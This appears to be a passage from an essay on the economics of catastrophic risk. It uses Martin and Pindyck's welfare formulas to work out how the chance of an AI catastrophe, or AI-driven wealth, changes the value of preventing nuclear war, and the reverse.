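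But most nuclear wars would leave survivors, and so might some AI catastrophes. Suppose a nuclear war would halve the world's consumption, and there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe before it. At η = 2, if the AI catastrophe would kill everyone, that risk reduces the expected welfare gain from preventing the war by 10%. If it would instead leave everyone alive but halve their consumption, the risk increases the expected gain by 10%. The two effects cancel out if half of AI catastrophes would kill everyone and the rest would halve consumption. At η = 3, they cancel out if three-quarters would kill everyone.

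If only a quarter of AI catastrophes killed everyone, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses for AI takeovers, the 10% AI risk would make preventing nuclear war about 5% more valuable at η = 2. This should not reassure anyone who works on nuclear risk, because it assumes that people who had lost control to AI would still live on half their old consumption and could still suffer a nuclear war, even though the AI might well control the weapons.

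A nuclear war that humanity survives has a smaller effect on the value of preventing a later AI catastrophe than one that kills everyone. If there is a 5% chance of a war that kills five billion people, preventing the AI catastrophe saves about 3% fewer lives on average, because fewer people would be alive to save. Preventing it still improves humanity's chance of survival by the same amount, unless the war also changes the AI risk. The amount people would pay to prevent the AI catastrophe could rise or fall, because the survivors would be poorer and economists disagree about whether being poorer makes death a greater or smaller loss.

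AI could also make people much richer. Martin and Pindyck show that their formulas work for good surprises as well as bad ones. If AI raised everyone's consumption tenfold, a nuclear war that halved consumption would reduce welfare by only a tenth as much as it would today (at η = 2), because people would still have five times as much as they do now. The prospect of wealth from AI therefore weakens the economic case for preventing nuclear war. But if richer lives are better, it strengthens the case for preventing extinction, because everyone would have more to lose.
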